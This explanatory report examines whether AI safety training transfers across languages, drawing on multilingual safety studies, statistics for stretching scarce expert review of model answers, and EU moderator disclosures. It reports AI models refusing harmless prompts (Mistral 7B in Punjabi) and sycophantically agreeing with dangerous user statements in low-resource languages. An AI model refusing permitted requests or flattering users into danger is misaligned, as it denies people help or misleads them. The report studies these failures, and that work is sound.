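Qin and colleagues trained four open models this way on questions in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. They tested the models in those languages and in Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese. GPT-4o graded each answer as safe, unsafe or invalid, and unsafe or invalid answers counted as failures. The table averages their results by language for two of the models on one set of harmful prompts.

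| Failure rate, before → after | Trained languages | Untrained languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9.7% → 1.3% | 28.9% → 2.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.7% → 2.2% | 27.0% → 15.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, leaving out Swahili | 13.7% → 2.2% | 13.4% → 4.8% |

For Llama 3, the gap between untrained and trained languages shrank from about 19 percentage points to about one. The model's failure rate in Swahili fell from 69.5% to 4.1%, although the training included no Swahili. Its scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics barely fell.

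Qwen3 still failed often in Swahili because it knows too little of the language. Its failure rate fell only from 94.9% to 67.6%, or to 63.8% with a second version of the method (57.1% invalid answers and 6.7% unsafe ones). Qin and colleagues found that the model had reasoned safely in English but couldn't turn the result into a valid Swahili answer. An unreadable reply is better than dangerous instructions, but it doesn't help a Swahili speaker in a crisis.

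The method needs good translations of the questions and a model that already has strong safeguards in English. Two other AI models, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, regraded the same answers and ranked the competing methods consistently. This makes an error peculiar to GPT-4o less likely, though all three models could still miss the same problems in Javanese.

### Twelve South Asian languages

Other studies tested whether existing models behave equally safely across languages, without training them further. These studies show how safely the models behave for users of different languages, but they don't isolate the effect of English training, because developers rarely disclose exactly which languages they trained on.

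For IndicSafe, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri gave ten models the same 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages. The prompts covered subjects such as caste, religion and health misinformation, and native speakers translated them from English. GPT-4o labelled the answers (the previous section describes its errors as a judge). The answers to a prompt received the same label in every language only 12.8% of the time. For example, GPT-4o labelled answers about whether Brahmins are superior to other castes unsafe in English and Hindi, but safe or ambiguous in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi.

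The 12.8% figure makes the inconsistency look worse than it is, because one unusual label among 12 counts as disagreement. If each language independently received the usual label 84% of the time, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time (0.84^12 ≈ 0.12). Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also report consistency rates by model, from 58.0% for Mistral 7B to 84.8% for Grok-3. Some of the remaining inconsistency may come from the judge rather than the models.

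GPT-4o labelled 49.5% of Qwen 1.5's answers unsafe, compared with 2.6% of Claude Sonnet 4's and 1.0% of Grok-3's. Each model's share of safe answers also varied by language, with a standard deviation of 4 to 14 percentage points. Qwen 1.5 varied least, but only because few of its answers were safe in any language, so a small gap between languages does not show that a model is safe.

Models can also refuse too much. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. A developer that tested only harmful prompts and counted refusals might conclude that safety training had transferred well, even though Punjabi speakers could hardly use the model.

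### Agreeing with the user

Preference training often makes models sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with users whether or not the users are right. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six open models in 38 languages on 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities. They gave each model a user's statement and two fixed replies, one that agreed and one that disagreed or declined to help. They calculated which reply the model was more likely to give, so the test needed no grader. Two volunteers per language checked the machine translations.

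The table shows how often each model favoured the agreeing reply. The last column covers five languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that are nearly absent from the data used to train models to follow instructions.

| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 least-covered languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
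| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Every model agreed 11 to 36 percentage points more often in the least-covered languages than in the high-resource ones. The gap was about as large for dangerous topics as for neutral ones.

Shah and colleagues interpret this as models colluding with users, but in many cases the models may have lost their preference for disagreeing simply because they barely understood the text. A model that understood neither reply would choose the agreeing one about half the time, and most of the figures in the last column are not far from 50%. Poor comprehension can't easily explain the worst results, in which several models favoured agreement more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

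A model that doesn't understand Khmer needs more Khmer text before safety training can help much. If it understands Khmer but still agrees with dangerous statements, it needs better safety training, and people who can judge whether the training worked.

Sarvam-M and Gemma 3 had almost no gap between high-resource and low-resource languages. Shah and colleagues attribute this to training and vocabularies that suit Indian languages, which make up part of the low-resource group. Suitable training and vocabulary can therefore close the gap for a language, but Sarvam-M's good results in Indian languages did not carry over to Khmer.

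The models tested have at most 24 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. The test also had models choose between two fixed replies rather than hold a conversation. The statements were translations, so they don't include opinions that are controversial in only one country.

### Albanian, and a review of 50 studies

Some researchers write prompts directly in the language being tested instead of translating them. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) presents 2,951 short prompts written in Albanian, which has about 7.5 million speakers. The prompts cover 11 categories, including violence, health and radicalisation. A project manager checked that each prompt fitted its category.

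Zaghouani and colleagues have not yet tested any models on the prompts, so the gap between Albanian and English has not been measured. They know of no earlier safety test made specifically for Albanian, which shows how much basic work remains. The dataset uses only standard written Albanian, and they warn that it leaves out the Gheg and Tosk dialects and local slang, in which people often express threats and insults. A model could therefore pass the test and still miss threats made in dialect or slang.

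*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 50 studies selected from about 1,500 records, concludes that safety training in English doesn't transfer reliably to other languages, and that safeguards have been weaker in some languages than in others. The review doesn't calculate an average gap, which would mean little because the studies use different models, languages and graders.

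Lemofouet and colleagues identify uneven language coverage in the models' original training data as a main cause. Other causes include a lack of preference data from native speakers and the splitting of words in some languages into many small fragments. Lemofouet and colleagues also cite research showing that teaching a model a new language can weaken its existing safety training, even when the new text is harmless. A team that adapts a global model to its own language should therefore repeat the safety tests afterwards.

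The review covers only studies in English and may have missed local work, but its conclusion is compatible with Qin and colleagues' results. Safety behaviour can transfer to a language the model already understands, particularly when developers deliberately train for transfer. Good behaviour in English is not enough to show that the transfer has happened.

### General norms and local knowledge

Native speakers can identify harms that are hard for outsiders to recognise. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), paid native speakers of eight languages wrote 7,419 harmful prompts. They labelled each one global if people anywhere would recognise the harm, or local if recognising it requires knowledge of a culture or its history. One Filipino prompt asked why the Badjao shouldn't be educated. The Badjao are an indigenous group in the Philippines whom the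 education system has left out, but a foreign reviewer might not recognise the name.

The writers labelled 34% of the prompts as local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. The range may be partly due to writers understanding the labels differently, but local harms are clearly more than a few unusual cases.

The researchers then trained a model in six of the languages. Training only on local harms reduced harmful answers to global prompts by 77.8%, more than training only on global harms did. Training only on global harms also reduced harmful answers to local prompts, but by less. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the researchers checked its grades against people's. Because the training covered all six languages, the experiment tested transfer between kinds of harm rather than between languages. Still, it suggests that local examples also teach general norms, and that they are harder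 to replace than general examples.

This required few prompts from native speakers. Aakanksha and colleagues started with 100 in each language, half of them about local harms, and had an AI model produce thousands of variations. But the model could only vary the harms that people had already described.

Facts are harder than norms to transfer from English to other languages. Lemofouet and colleagues cite research in which an OpenAI open-weight model, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. The model may well have learned in English not to recommend poison, but it also needed information linking the products' Hausa names to poisons. A nurse in Kano might recognise those names immediately, but preference comparisons written in English in California are unlikely to mention them.

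Even a million more English comparisons about politeness wouldn't help a reward model judge which legal answer is correct, as the formula for its loss shows. Suppose an English-trained reward model compares the two Swahili answers to the dismissed worker in Dar es Salaam, one giving her thirty days and the other three years. Both are clear and polite. If the model has learned nothing about Tanzanian employment law, it might give them the same score. The probability it assigns to either answer being better is then σ(0) = 0.5, which is no better than chance. It may even prefer the three-year answer if that answer is longer or sounds more confident.

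Tanzanian lawyers could compare answers about Tanzanian law in English instead of Swahili, and the model might then use what it learned when answering in Swahili. This would be useful because more of the country's lawyers may be willing to work in English, the language of its judgments. Transfer would reduce the need for review in Swahili, but the developer would still need Tanzanian lawyers. It would also still need a local doctor to check a national drug list, though the doctor could do so in English.

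Some general habits would also make local mistakes less harmful. A model trained in English to ask where a user lives might do the same in Swahili, which would prevent some of the wrong-country answers described earlier. It might also learn to give the date of the law it relies on and to suggest checking a deadline with the relevant public body.

### Who checks that transfer happened

A developer can't confirm transfer without judging answers in the untrained languages. Most of the studies relied mainly on software for this.

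| Study | How the researchers judged the answers |
|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Automated toxicity classifier |
| Wu and colleagues | AI models, with native or advanced speakers for some language pairs |
| Dang and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Aakanksha and colleagues | GPT-4, checked against people |
| Qin and colleagues | GPT-4o, then two other AI models |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | GPT-4o, with bilingual annotators checking 5% |
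| Shah and colleagues | No grader, because models chose between fixed replies |

The people in these studies mostly read languages with tens of millions of speakers, and AI judges can be unreliable in smaller languages. This makes it hardest to check whether training carries over to those smaller languages, where it is also most likely to fail.

For general norms, reviewers don't need to be lawyers or doctors. A fluent speaker can usually tell whether a model has refused to help with a burglary, whether the refusal makes sense and whether the model also refuses harmless questions. If English safety training transfers, developers could use local professionals mainly for answers that depend on local law or medical practice. To show that its English training works in Albanian, a developer could start with the 2,951 existing prompts. It would then need Albanian speakers, including some who grew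 up speaking Gheg, to read the answers and add the threats and insults that the prompts leave out.

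## Getting the most from a small number of expert hours

Suppose a developer hires a Tanzanian lawyer for 60 hours to check a model's Swahili answers about employment law. At 30 minutes per answer, she can check 120 answers, which the developer picks at random from the thousands the model has written.

### What 120 checks can show

If she finds no serious errors, the model may still make some. Call the true share of seriously wrong answers p. The chance that 120 random answers include none of them is (1 − p)^120. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

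(1 − p)^120 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/120) ≈ 0.025

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 2.5%, or one answer in 40, with 95% confidence. For n checks, the limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

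If the chatbot answers 10,000 such questions a month, an error rate of 2.5% would mislead 250 people. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the lawyer would have to check 3,000 answers without finding an error, which would take 1,500 hours. One error among the 120 would raise the limit to about 3.9%.

The limit applies to the sample as a whole. If the 120 answers are split evenly across ten areas of law, each area gets 12, and finding no errors in those 12 is compatible with an error rate of 22% in that area.

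*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* points out that a count of zero also depends on how thoroughly people looked. If the lawyer notices only 70% of serious errors, the limit for the whole sample rises from 2.5% to about 3.5%. The developer could estimate how many she misses by including some answers it knows to be wrong among those she reviews, without telling her which they are.

### Correcting machine grades with expert grades

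A model judge could grade all the answers, but if it is too generous, its average grade will be too high. One solution is to have experts grade some of the same answers, then correct the model's average by the mean gap between its grades and theirs on those answers. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) used an early form of this method, now usually called prediction-powered inference.

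Suppose the judge grades like the bilingual generalist in the invented example near the start. On 100 answers, the judge approves 90 and the lawyer 80, so the judge's approval rate is 10 percentage points too high. If the judge approves 86% of the remaining answers, subtracting those 10 points gives a corrected estimate of 76%.

That estimate is less reliable than the lawyer's 80% alone. The judge and the lawyer disagreed on 20 answers, 15 in one direction and five in the other, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which answers were in the sample. The variance (a measure of spread) is 0.19 for the gap and 0.16 for the lawyer's own grades. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) reports a similar problem in a study of deforestation. With a weak predictor, the method needed 40 labelled examples to reach a conclusion that took 35 without the method.

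Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this by adding a weight, λ:

estimate = expert average + λ × (machine average on the other answers − machine average on the expert's answers)

A weight of 0 leaves the judge's grades out, and a weight of 1 applies the full correction. Any weight fixed in advance gives an estimate that is right on average, even if the judge is biased. When machine grades are plentiful, the best weight is the covariance of the two sets of grades (how far they vary together) divided by the variance of the judge's grades. In the example, the covariance is 0.75 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.03 and the judge's variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the weight is one third. The estimate is then 80% + (86% − 90%)/3 ≈ 78.7%. The judge graded the lawyer's 100 answers slightly higher than the rest, which suggests that her sample was a little better than average, so the formula lowers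 her result.

### How many expert grades a judge is worth

The gain depends on r, the correlation between the judge's grades and the expert's. Write V for the variance of the expert's grades, W for the variance of the judge's and C for their covariance. With unlimited machine grades, the variance that remains per expert grade is:

V − 2λC + λ²W

This is smallest when λ = C/W, where it equals V − C²/W, or V(1 − r²). Averaging n grades divides the variance by n, so n expert grades with the judge's help are as precise as n/(1 − r²) without it. In the example r is 0.25, so 100 expert grades with the judge's help are only as precise as 107 without it.

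The table applies the formula to the judges of German law and Bashkir text described earlier.

| Judge | r | Multiplier | What 120 expert grades are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| German law cases | 0.76 | 2.4 | 284 |
| Bashkir, grammar | 0.46 | 1.3 | 152 |
| Bashkir, correctness of the language | 0.16 | 1.03 | 123 |

The Bashkir figures are only illustrative, because they are rank correlations and the formula requires ordinary correlations. For the German judge, the multiplier falls to 1.7 on solutions written by models. The pattern is still discouraging, because the method helps least where judges are weak, which is often in the languages with the fewest experts. Judges on the grammar and translation benchmark are one exception, with a correlation of about 0.8 in low-resource languages, but nobody has shown a similar result for legal advice in those languages.

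Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a model judge can at most double the value of the expert grades, however many answers it grades, if it is no more accurate at grading answers as right or wrong than the tested model is at answering. In their experiments, the gain stayed below twofold in almost every case. The main exception was when leading models graded a much weaker one. The German judge may have done better because it had an expert's reference solution for every case, which made grading easier than solving. A Tanzanian lawyer could write such solutions too, but that would take some of her 60 hours.

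A high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee any gain, because graders who approve most answers often agree by chance.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests aiming for an r² of at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and dropping the judge if r² is below 0.2. By this standard, the Bashkir judges were barely worth using for grammar and useless for correctness. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human grades for each system under test, with 15 as the minimum.

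The number of machine grades matters as well:

effective sample = n / (1 − r²(1 − n/N))

Here N is the total number of answers. If there are only 500 answers and the lawyer grades 120 of them, her grades are worth 214 at the German correlation, rather than 284.

This assumes that the developer picks the answers the lawyer grades at random from the set the judge grades, and that her grades are correct. The developer also can't use those answers to improve the judge's instructions, because the judge would then look more accurate on them than on the rest. The formula requires the correlation between grades of individual answers, so the Colombian judge's 0.88 can't be used, because it measured how similarly the judge ranked whole models. In one of Chaganty and colleagues' tests, an automatic measure ranked systems much as people did, but its correlation with people's grades of one system's answers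 was only 0.31.

Comparing two models is riskier than scoring one, because an LLM judge may be generous to one and harsh to the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction that works for one model may not suit another. Arawjo simulated comparisons between equally good systems using uncorrected judge scores. Even when the judge agreed with people at a kappa of 0.81, a standard test could find a false difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

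### Choosing which answers the expert sees

A simple way to improve on a purely random sample is to sort the answers into groups by machine score, have the lawyer grade the same share of each group, and weight each group's average by its size. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on existing human grades, revealing only the grades each method selected. With ten groups, adding a correction like the one above reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5% in the main tests. Sorting and correcting use much of the same information, so a developer with little statistical help could sort the answers and skip the correction.

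Item response theory, which comes from standardised testing, estimates how much each question reveals about a model:

chance of a correct answer, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The information a question provides is a²p(1 − p), which is highest when its difficulty matches the model's ability. If a is 1, a question the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly provides 0.25 units, and one with a 95% chance provides about 0.05. One well-matched question is therefore worth about five easy ones. In an adaptive test, software picks the most informative question, updates its estimate of the model's ability after each grade, and stops when the standard error, 1/√(total information), is small enough.

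Choosing test questions carefully can greatly reduce how many are needed. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) used 100 selected questions to estimate models' scores on MMLU, a 57-subject exam, to within about two percentage points on average. But MMLU has an answer key, and researchers had already run many models on it. Metabench, a similar project, used more than 5,000 model records to estimate its questions' properties, according to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026).

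An open-ended test in Swahili has no such records. Lawyers grading 30 models' answers to 250 questions, at ten minutes per answer, would spend 1,250 hours before the method saved any time. Marivate considers this need for initial human grades the method's main limitation for the languages with the fewest resources. A multiple-choice test built from state examinations, like Taiwan's, largely avoids the problem because software can grade it from the official answer key.

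Choosing only the most informative questions can leave out important ones. A question that nearly every model answers correctly, such as whether a certain dose is lethal, provides little information, but a developer would badly want to know if a model got it wrong. The share of selected questions a model gets wrong may also differ from its error rate on the whole test, as *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) notes, so the developer can't report that share as the model's error rate.

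Researchers also use item response theory to find likely mistakes in answer keys. If weak models get a legal question right and strong ones get it wrong, a lawyer should check the key. Checking these questions may be a better use of scarce experts' time.

Active learning chooses the answers whose grades would most improve a model, such as the judge itself. A common rule is to pick those with the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

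entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This time p is the judge's estimate of the chance that an answer is right. Entropy is 1 when p is 50% and about 0.29 when p is 95%. The lawyer grades the most uncertain answers, the developer retrains the judge on her grades, and the process repeats. Without some initial expert grades, the developer can't tell whether the judge tends to be uncertain when it is wrong. A judge that has learned the Kenyan limit might estimate a 95% chance that three years is right for the dismissed worker in Dar es Salaam, so the lawyer would never see the answer.

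An experiment in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows how much bias can limit this approach. A Llama judge helped identify the top items in a ranking from a limited number of comparisons. Choosing the comparisons more cleverly raised the share of top items found only from 50% to 51%. Correcting the judge's bias instead raised it to 61%, and doing both raised it to 82%.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends collecting more human grades for the kinds of answers a judge predicts poorly. That makes sense if the developer knows which kinds those are. Liu and colleagues found that using the judge's confidence to identify them can increase error, because people's grades may vary widely even where its confidence is high. A trial round of grading can help, but it uses expert hours. In one comparison across 19 question-answering systems, an active method beat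 random selection for 18 but beat simple sorting for only four.

### Drafts, student work and filters

Experts can also save time by correcting drafts instead of writing them. In Japan, a model drafted grading criteria for specialists to correct, and in Colombia, law students and a legal team wrote questions for specialists to review. Neither project reported how long its experts would have taken to write the material themselves, so the time saved is unknown. Where a model writes the local language badly, students are probably better drafters. They can find the statute and write the question, and the lawyer can then look for missing exceptions.

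A draft can also anchor its reviewer, pulling her judgment towards what is already on the page. In the Japanese project, the final review found about 18 problems that came from the model's drafts and that the specialists had let through. This is indirect evidence of anchoring, since the specialists may simply have overlooked the problems.

Anchoring can also make reviewers seem more consistent than they are. Chaganty and colleagues asked some workers to rate summaries and others to edit them, then used the amount of editing as a score. The editors disagreed about a third as much as the raters, relative to the differences between summaries, though editing cost $0.40 per summary instead of $0.15. Some of the improvement may be real, since editing makes people read closely, but people who start from the same text and change little will also produce similar scores.

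A developer could measure how much drafts anchor the lawyer reviewing them by putting a wrong deadline into ten of every 100 and comparing how often she misses it with how often she gets the deadline wrong when she writes the answer herself. A precaution that takes less work is to have her note the deadline and the right public body before she opens the draft.

Filtering out easy cases saves the most time but carries the greatest risk. Suppose an automated judge rates 8,000 of 10,000 answers as fine with high confidence, and 2% of those are seriously wrong. It flags the other 2,000 as doubtful, and 20% of them are wrong. A lawyer who checks 120 of the doubtful answers would find about 24 errors, compared with about seven in a random sample of the same size. This works very well for finding mistakes to fix, but 160 of the 560 errors are among the answers nobody checks. If she moved 30 of her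 checks to the high-confidence group and found nothing wrong, the error rate there could still be nearly 10%.

### A second reviewer or a second answer

If two lawyers are available, they can check the same answers or different ones. The variance of the average grade shows which is better:

variance = (variance between answers + variance between reviewers / k) / n

Here n is the number of answers and k is the number of reviewers for each answer. In Chaganty and colleagues' data on whether answers were correct, the variance was 0.15 between answers and 0.14 between reviewers. If reviewers can give 120 grades in total, grading 120 answers once each gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and grading 60 answers twice each gives about 12. Under the formula, spreading a fixed number of grades over more answers always reduces the margin of error, however much the reviewers disagree.

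That changes when new test items take a long time to prepare. If preparing an item takes c times as long as grading it, a second reviewer is the better investment when:

c × (variance between reviewers / variance between answers) > 2

With the figures above, a second reviewer is worth more than a new item only if preparing the item takes more than about twice as long as grading an answer to it. Localising a Japanese consultation took about an hour of physicians' time. If grading an answer to it takes ten minutes, preparation takes six times as long as grading (c = 6), and a second reviewer is worth more. Once the items exist, c is close to zero and the second lawyer should grade different answers.

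The formula also works only if reviewers' mistakes cancel out over many answers. If the only lawyer misremembers how to count the thirty days, having that lawyer check more answers won't correct the error. A second reviewer is therefore most valuable for the answer key or rubric, where one mistake affects every grade that follows.

The developer could split its 60 hours between two lawyers. The first would check 100 answers, and the second would recheck a random 20 of them without seeing the first lawyer's grades. If they found no serious errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 3% instead of 2.5%. Twenty answers are too few for a precise estimate of kappa, but they could reveal that the lawyers disagree about whether weekends count.

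## What regulators require and developers disclose about review by language

A user in Dar es Salaam is unlikely to find out whether a chatbot's developer has hired even one Tanzanian lawyer for 60 hours. Social media companies have to disclose more about their reviewers. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report every six months on their content moderators, including their qualifications and linguistic expertise, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules or the law rather than grading AI answers, but their numbers show how large technology companies divide human reviewers among languages.

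### Moderators by language

The table gives reviewer counts for eight of the EU's 24 official languages. Meta's counts cover Facebook and Instagram together for January to June 2025 (Meta, 2025). The TikTok and YouTube counts, from late 2024, come from INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*. The second column gives Meta's reviewer count for each language divided by the number of Facebook users in the countries where that language is the main one.

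| Language | Meta | Meta, per million Facebook users | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 635 | 17 | 532 | 250 |
| Italian | 343 | 9 | 290 | 175 |
| Polish | 135 | 6 | 146 | 230 |
| Slovak | 69 | 21 | 33 | 11 |
| Danish | 23 | 5 | 15 | 19 |
| Latvian | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Maltese | 1 | more than 1 | none listed | none listed |
| Irish | 0 | 0 | none listed | none listed |

The smallest languages have very few reviewers, but a language's size doesn't fully explain how many it gets. Meta has more reviewers per user for Slovak than for German. TikTok listed 22 Latvian moderators when Meta had three or four, so a lack of Latvian speakers can't be the reason for Meta's low number.

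In a report covering April to September, X listed 1,117 of its 1,275 moderators under English and one each under Italian and Bulgarian. The Media Leader reports that users wrote 78 times as many posts in Italian as in Bulgarian.

Some very widely spoken languages also have few moderators relative to their volume of posts. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the number of moderators with the number of posts in each language. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, whose speakers mostly live outside Europe, had fewer moderators per post than English on every platform. On average, they had 55% as many per post as English on YouTube and 7.5% as many on X.

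The total number of moderators has fallen since these counts. Meta had about 5,900 EU moderators in its latest report, down from about 7,700 in March 2026, according to Social Media Today. TikTok had 3,738 in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 two years earlier.

### What the counts leave out

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) points out that a moderator who speaks three languages may appear in the figures three times. Companies also change whom they count. A Danish government study, *Is There a Human in the Loop?* (Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy, 2024), found that Meta had reported 147 Spanish-speaking moderators. By the end of that year the figure was 3,110, almost certainly because Meta had begun to include people who review Spanish posts from the rest of the world.

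Thousands of other moderators have no language listed. Meta has about 4,600 "language agnostic" reviewers worldwide, who handle material such as nude photographs. YouTube reported 6,024 such reviewers for the second half of 2025 without explaining what they did. In an earlier report, YouTube said that they also handle some posts whose language it can't identify. A reviewer who can't read a post in an unusual dialect may therefore decide whether it is a threat.

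The Danish centre adds that platforms don't report what share of the posts in each language they moderate. The counts also cover only official EU languages, so they leave out Arabic, Turkish and Russian, which millions of people in the EU speak.

The counts also don't show who knows the law. At X, a moderator checks a post first against the company's rules and then against local law, and can pass difficult cases to legal specialists and finally to the company's lawyers. This is a sensible way to use a few experts, but X's table doesn't show whether anyone in that chain knows both Bulgarian and Bulgarian law.

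The DSA also requires large platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation in each official language. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram did this for all 24 languages in the second half of 2025. X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, so their figures for Latvia would combine posts in Latvian and Russian.

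Even a complete set of accuracy figures can mislead. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for its moderation of users' posts but a recall of 0.15%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that a system catches:

recall = rule-breaking posts caught / all rule-breaking posts

The two figures are compatible if about 1.1% of the posts broke the rules. A system that missed nearly all of them would still be right about the other 98.9%. YouTube removes millions of posts, so it may have calculated recall in an unusual way. Facebook reported accuracy that rounds to 100% and recall of 52%, so its system missed about half the rule-breaking posts. To measure recall in Latvian, somebody has to read a sample of the Latvian posts that the software left up.

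### What the law asks of AI developers

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) uses these platform reports as a model for AI developers, and cites X's gaps between languages as an example of what they can reveal. OpenAI's totals for its physician panel don't show how much review each language received. A useful entry for Swahili would give the number of reviewers, where they are licensed, how many answers they read, and how many of those they found seriously wrong.

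The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating the reviewers. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires the system's design to let those people interpret its output correctly. Neither article mentions language, but a person who can't read Latvian could hardly interpret a legal analysis written in it. Article 10 requires the data used to develop and test such systems to reflect the place where people will use them, as far as is necessary for the system's purpose.

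These duties apply to uses such as helping a judge research the law or deciding which emergency patients to treat first. They generally don't apply when a dismissed worker asks a general-purpose chatbot about a deadline. The Act originally set the duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them for such uses until December 2027 at the latest.

The DSA requires disclosure but sets no minimum number of moderators for any language, although the Danish centre recommended that it do so. Disclosures can still lead the Commission to ask questions. In 2024 it demanded internal documents from X after X's report showed that the company had cut its moderators by almost 20% and its coverage from 11 EU languages to seven, according to EUbusiness. An X representative replied that automated tools were more effective than people, Galvin reported. Outside the EU,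 Meta also describes its moderators' linguistic expertise in a report for Türkiye.

### A post in Myanmar

The best-known failure of moderation outside English happened in Myanmar, where the army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya into Bangladesh in 2017. In *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages*, Nicholas and Bhatia cite it as a case where poor moderation contributed to violence.

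A United Nations fact-finding mission described its own experience of Facebook's complaints system in its detailed 2018 report. A post called a human rights defender a traitor for supposedly cooperating with the mission, and some of the comments called for his death. The mission reported the post four times, and each time Facebook replied that the post didn't break its standards. Facebook removed the post weeks later, after the mission contacted the company directly, but copies continued to circulate.

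The mission called Facebook's response to hate speech slow and ineffective. It also regretted that the company couldn't provide figures on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar, which the mission needed to judge whether the response was adequate. One post can't show how often moderators made this mistake, or whether a shortage of Burmese speakers caused it. But anyone who relied on Facebook's decisions would have wrongly counted the four complaints as reports of a harmless post.

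### How a lack of reviewers can hide errors

The same thing can happen with AI answers. If few people check the answers in a language, they record few errors, so the developer concludes that those answers are safe and spends its money elsewhere.

Suppose a model gives seriously wrong answers 2% of the time in English and 8% in Swahili, and reviewers read 1,000 English answers and 20 Swahili answers each month. They would find about 20 errors in English and one or two in Swahili. The chance that they find none in Swahili is 0.92^20, or about 19%. A manager who assigned reviewers according to the number of errors found would give English at least ten times as many reviewers as Swahili, although the error rate is four times as high in Swahili.

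X's hiring policy could produce this result. The company says it hired people who spoke the languages most common in the reports its moderators had reviewed. If Bulgarian speakers stop reporting abuse because nobody acts on it, X will seem to have less need for moderators who speak Bulgarian. X also trains its abuse detector on violations it found in the past, so a language with few reviewers may supply few training examples. Meta similarly uses its reviewers' decisions to improve its software.

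Meta's figures allow a rough test. For each language, the company reports what share of Facebook's automated removals it later reversed.

| Language | Reviewers | Automated removals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3,045 | 20.6% |
| German | 635 | 18.5% |
| Italian | 343 | 23.1% |
| Romanian | 84 | 6.0% |
| Slovenian | 13 | 5.9% |
| Estonian | 3 | 6.4% |
| Maltese | 1 | 24.7% |
| Irish | 0 | 6.3% |

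The rank correlation between the number of reviewers and the reversal rate is about 0.48 across all 24 languages and 0.66 without Maltese. Languages with more reviewers tend to have higher rates of acknowledged mistakes, as one would expect if reviewers bring mistakes to light.

Meta does not draw this link, and there are other explanations. The software may remove only the most obvious violations in smaller languages, which would produce fewer mistakes. People in larger countries may also appeal more often. Meta warns that not every reversal corrects an error and that some errors are never reversed. The Maltese rate is the highest, though it may be based on very few removals. Finding out which explanation is right would require independent speakers to read random samples of posts in each language, including posts that Facebook left up.

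Some evidence suggests that companies can depart from the pattern. YouTube has proportionally more moderators for some other European languages than for English. The number of Danish-speaking moderators at Meta rose from six in the Danish centre's 2024 study to 39 by the end of that year, a much larger proportional increase than for Swedish or Finnish. The publicity may have helped, although changes in counting could explain part of the rise. By mid-2025 the number had fallen to 23. The centre's *Ugennemsigtige rapporter peger på huller i techgiganters indholdsmoderation* (August 2026) still found that platforms gave the EU's languages unequal priority.

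### Setting priorities by number of users

Companies have a reasonable argument for starting with the languages that have the most users. A lawyer needs 60 hours to check 120 answers in either Latvian or German, and equally precise results require checking the same number of answers in each. Facebook has about 37 million users in Germany and Austria and 1.1 million in Latvia, so the same check would cost about 34 times as much per user in Latvian. OpenAI gave ChatGPT's large number of users in India as a reason for starting its cultural benchmark there.

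*Inequalities and Content Moderation* links weak moderation in parts of Africa to companies' view that these markets bring in little money. A report summarised by the Social Science Research Council found that language-technology experts in poorer countries often feel that companies ignore or underuse them, so a lack of suitable people is not always the obstacle.

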